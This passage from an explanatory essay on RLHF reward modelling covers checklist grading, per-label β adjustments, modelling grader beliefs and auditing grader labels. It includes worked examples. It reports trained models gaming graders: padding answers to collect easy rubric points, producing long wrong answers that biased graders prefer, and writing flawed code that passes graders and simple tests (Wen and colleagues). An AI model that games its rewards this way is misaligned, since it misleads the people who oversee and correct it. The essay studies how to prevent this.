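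Trained answers were about four times as long as untrained ones, but length was not the main problem. A version trained to write 42% less scored 27.1 on the doctors' criteria, hardly better than 26.0. It helped more to put the same criteria into groups and give an answer credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it. The score was then 34.9.

To see why grouping helps, suppose two criteria are worth one point each, and the model recognises emergencies 20% of the time but never mentions water. If the points are summed, adding a reminder about water to every answer earns one point per answer. If the criteria are grouped, so that an answer gets two points for meeting both and none otherwise, the reminder earns only 0.4 points on average. Raising the rate of recognised emergencies from 20% to 40% would then earn another 0.4 points, compared with 0.2 under the sum.

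The paper's full method also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 36.8, but a much simpler method, in which the grader read the whole checklist and gave one score, matched it within the margin of error. Both scored far below the untrained model's 54.1. The effect of training on summed checklists varied by subject, lowering the equivalent scores by 11 points in science and 7 in general conversation but raising them by 16 in writing.

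The grader in these experiments considered every feature. The reward was still a poor guide, because easy items could make up for a missing important one. Making graders rate more items will therefore not protect the most important features if the developer then adds up the ratings.

### Why one value of β is not enough

Developers can also keep the grades they have and change how the reward model learns from them. For example, they can allow for hurried graders by lowering β, the parameter in the logistic choice formula that represents how reliably people choose the better answer. But a single lower β can't correct a mistake that most graders share.

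Suppose 70% of graders choose a long, wrong answer over a short, right one. Let Δ be the reward model's score for the long answer minus its score for the short one. To reproduce the votes, the reward model needs

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} = \frac{0.85}{\beta}$$

The gap is 0.85 when β is 1 and 4.2 when β is 0.2. The wrong answer scores higher for every positive β. Lowering β widens the gap, because less reliable graders would need a bigger difference between the answers to produce the same votes.

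The result changes if β depends on which answer a grader chose. Give the labels (the recorded choices) that favour the long answer a β of 0.2, and the rest a β of 1. The reward model then minimises

$$-0.7\log\sigma(0.2\,\Delta) - 0.3\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

which is smallest when Δ is about −1.06, so the right answer is now ahead. It moves ahead as soon as the β on the mistaken labels falls below 0.43, the point where 0.7 × β equals 0.3 × 1.

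The two σ terms no longer describe one grader choosing between two answers, because their probabilities don't add up to 1. In effect, the method gives some votes less influence than others.

Tiffany Horter and colleagues use this method in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. A language model estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and each label gets

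$$\beta = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big)$$

In the larger experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. A label with D = 0.2 therefore kept almost its full influence, while one with D = 0.5 had a β of only 0.05. These settings come close to discarding labels that look biased.

The experiment used about 29,000 questions designed to trigger known biases, such as anchoring. Horter and colleagues simulated graders who preferred the biased answer to the right one three times out of four. A model trained with the variable β answered 67.6% of new questions correctly, up from 42.4% before training. With fixed values of β from 0.1 to 1, or with random values, the trained model was right only about 2% of the time, the same failure as in the worked example but with a larger majority of grades favoring the wrong answer.

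On a much smaller set of questions, they also tried basing β only on whether a question was likely to cause bias, regardless of the answer chosen. The model was right 9.4% of the time, no better than with a fixed β (9.9%). It was right 54.6% of the time when β was based on the chosen answer. Similarly, in the worked example, giving all the labels for one pair the same lower β would leave the wrong answer ahead.

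### Learning from comparisons that are easier to judge

A lower β for hard comparisons can still help when the reward model also learns from easy ones. In *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, Shivam Singhal, Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan (2024) adjust the choice formula for how well a grader's choice is likely to match what the grader values. They estimate this reliability using signs of difficulty, such as how long the grader took. In a setting where graders were likely to be unreliable, their reward models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models from existing methods did.

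Suppose there are three hard comparisons for every easy one, and each is between a long, wrong answer and a short, right one. Graders choose the wrong answer in 70% of the hard comparisons but only 10% of the easy ones. The wrong answer wins 55% of the votes overall, so an ordinary reward model scores it higher. If β is lowered to 0.2 for the hard comparisons and kept at 1 for the easy ones, the right answer's reward is higher by about 1.1.

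This works only if the reward model can apply what it learned from easy comparisons to hard ones. It might learn from simple arithmetic that people prefer correct answers, but still be unable to identify which of two legal arguments is correct. The lower β would then remove a misleading signal about legal arguments without supplying a better one.

### What the grader believed

Lowering β means treating a mistaken label as weak evidence. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating it instead as good evidence about the answer the grader thought they saw. If a grader praises a program because they missed a security flaw, their praise shows how much they value a program without the flaw.

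In their theory, the true value of an answer is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the person cares about it. The person's feedback uses the same values but the features they believe are present:

$$G = \sum_k \lambda_k R_k, \qquad G_{\text{feedback}} = \sum_k \epsilon_k R_k$$

Here λ is how strongly a feature is really present, ε is how strongly the person believes it to be present, and R is how much they value it.

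Suppose a grader gives 3 points to a sound program, 3 to a program with a flaw they overlooked, and −2 to a program with a flaw they noticed. A developer who assumes the grader saw everything would estimate that a flaw takes away 0 points based on the second score, and 5 based on the third. The best compromise between them is 2.5. A developer who knows what the grader believed treats the second score as a score for a sound program, and correctly concludes that a flaw takes away 5.

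The calculation depends on the third program. If the grader never notices a flaw, every value of R for flaws fits the feedback equally well, including a value that rewards flaws. Lang and Forré prove more generally that feedback determines the value of every possible answer if the combinations of features the grader believes they have seen are varied enough, even when some of those beliefs are wrong. If the grader always leaves out correctness, more grading of the same kind won't meet that condition.

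The theory also requires the developer to know what the grader believed. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by allowing any model of beliefs that is flexible enough to represent the grader's actual beliefs, and they suggest using large AI models to build it. They have not tested the proposal on real feedback.

### Inferring what a grader left out

Attention-aware inverse planning infers what a person attended to from their behaviour. Banerjee and colleagues developed it after adding habits to value-guided construal in their driving simulations. They calculate how likely the observed driving would be under every construal a driver might have had, and find the habits that make all of the observed driving most probable.

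On a simple simulated road, they inferred the habits of 1,000 artificial drivers from 125 trips each. Their estimates of how likely drivers were to notice ice and traffic cones were accurate, but those for parked cars were less so. Hitting a parked car was so harmful that drivers usually took parked cars into account whatever their habits, which left little evidence of that habit in their driving.

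In one test, standard methods that assume full attention did not explain the driving. Banerjee and colleagues let such a method fit β, a rate of random actions, how much the driver discounted the future, and even a liking for driving on ice between cones. The inferred driver was more erratic than the real one and mostly avoided one of the two icy patches that the real one crossed.

The same approach could apply to grading. If C is the set of features a grader uses, the probability of choosing answer a over b is

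$$\Pr(a \succ b) = \sum_C P(C)\,\sigma\Big(\sum_{k \in C} w_k d_k\Big)$$

where d is the difference between the answers on a feature and w is its weight. Suppose answer a is 4 units better on accuracy and 1 unit worse on polish. If half the graders use both features and half use only polish, 61% choose a. The same percentage would result if everyone used both but gave accuracy about a third of its proper weight.

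A researcher can tell the two cases apart by using a pair of answers with a much larger difference in accuracy. If a is 20 units more accurate, nearly every grader who gives accuracy some weight will choose it. But if half the graders ignore accuracy, a still gets only 63% of the votes. To find out whether graders ignore accuracy, the researcher should therefore include some answers with very serious errors that take effort to find.

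The driving results may not transfer easily to grading. The simulated drivers' goals were known to begin with, whereas a grader's values are part of what a developer wants to learn. A verdict is also a single decision rather than the many that make up a trip, so the method would probably need many verdicts from each grader or records of what the grader read.

### Which labels to discount

Agreement among graders is a poor guide to which labels are mistaken. If a developer in the 70% example trusted the majority and gave the minority's labels a β of 0.2, the wrong answer's lead would grow from 0.85 to about 2.9.

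A language model can identify mistaken labels only if it doesn't make the same mistakes. In Horter and colleagues' larger experiment, the judge picked out the more biased answer in 82% of pairs. For the 21 biases it recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy after training was over 80 points higher than with a fixed β. For the four it recognised less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The judge also needed 20 examples of each bias with known answers, because it sometimes mistook the biased answer for the unbiased one.

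In these pairs, one answer was biased and the other was right, so identifying the biased answer also identified the right one. A developer with a judge that good might do just as well by training on the judge's choices and ignoring the graders. Horter and colleagues did not test this, as they compared their method only with fixed and random values of β. Model graders also tend to favour length more than people do, so on long answers a judge might agree with the labels that need discounting.

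Records of graders' behaviour could help correct for some mistakes. If a grader never reached the paragraph containing an error, their vote is weak evidence of how they would judge that error. The time a grader takes is harder to interpret, because a quick verdict may come from an expert or from someone who skimmed. The PreferRead workers who disagreed with each other had also read more slowly than those who agreed.

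The most direct evidence would come from having experts with plenty of time and access to the sources check a random sample of comparisons. Checking 200 labels that favoured the longer answer would show what share were right, to within about 7 percentage points. The developer could then discount similar labels accordingly, although the experts will miss some errors too.

The sample should come from the model's ordinary answers, because planted errors may be easier to detect than those that remain after training. Wen and colleagues tested a detection method that uses a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on programs from the model that Wen's group had trained.

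A developer would also have to repeat the audit after each round of training. Before Wen and colleagues trained their programming model, an audit would have found that a few simple tests caught most wrong programs. A developer who used that audit to set the discount would have given nearly full weight to graders' approvals of the trained model's programs.
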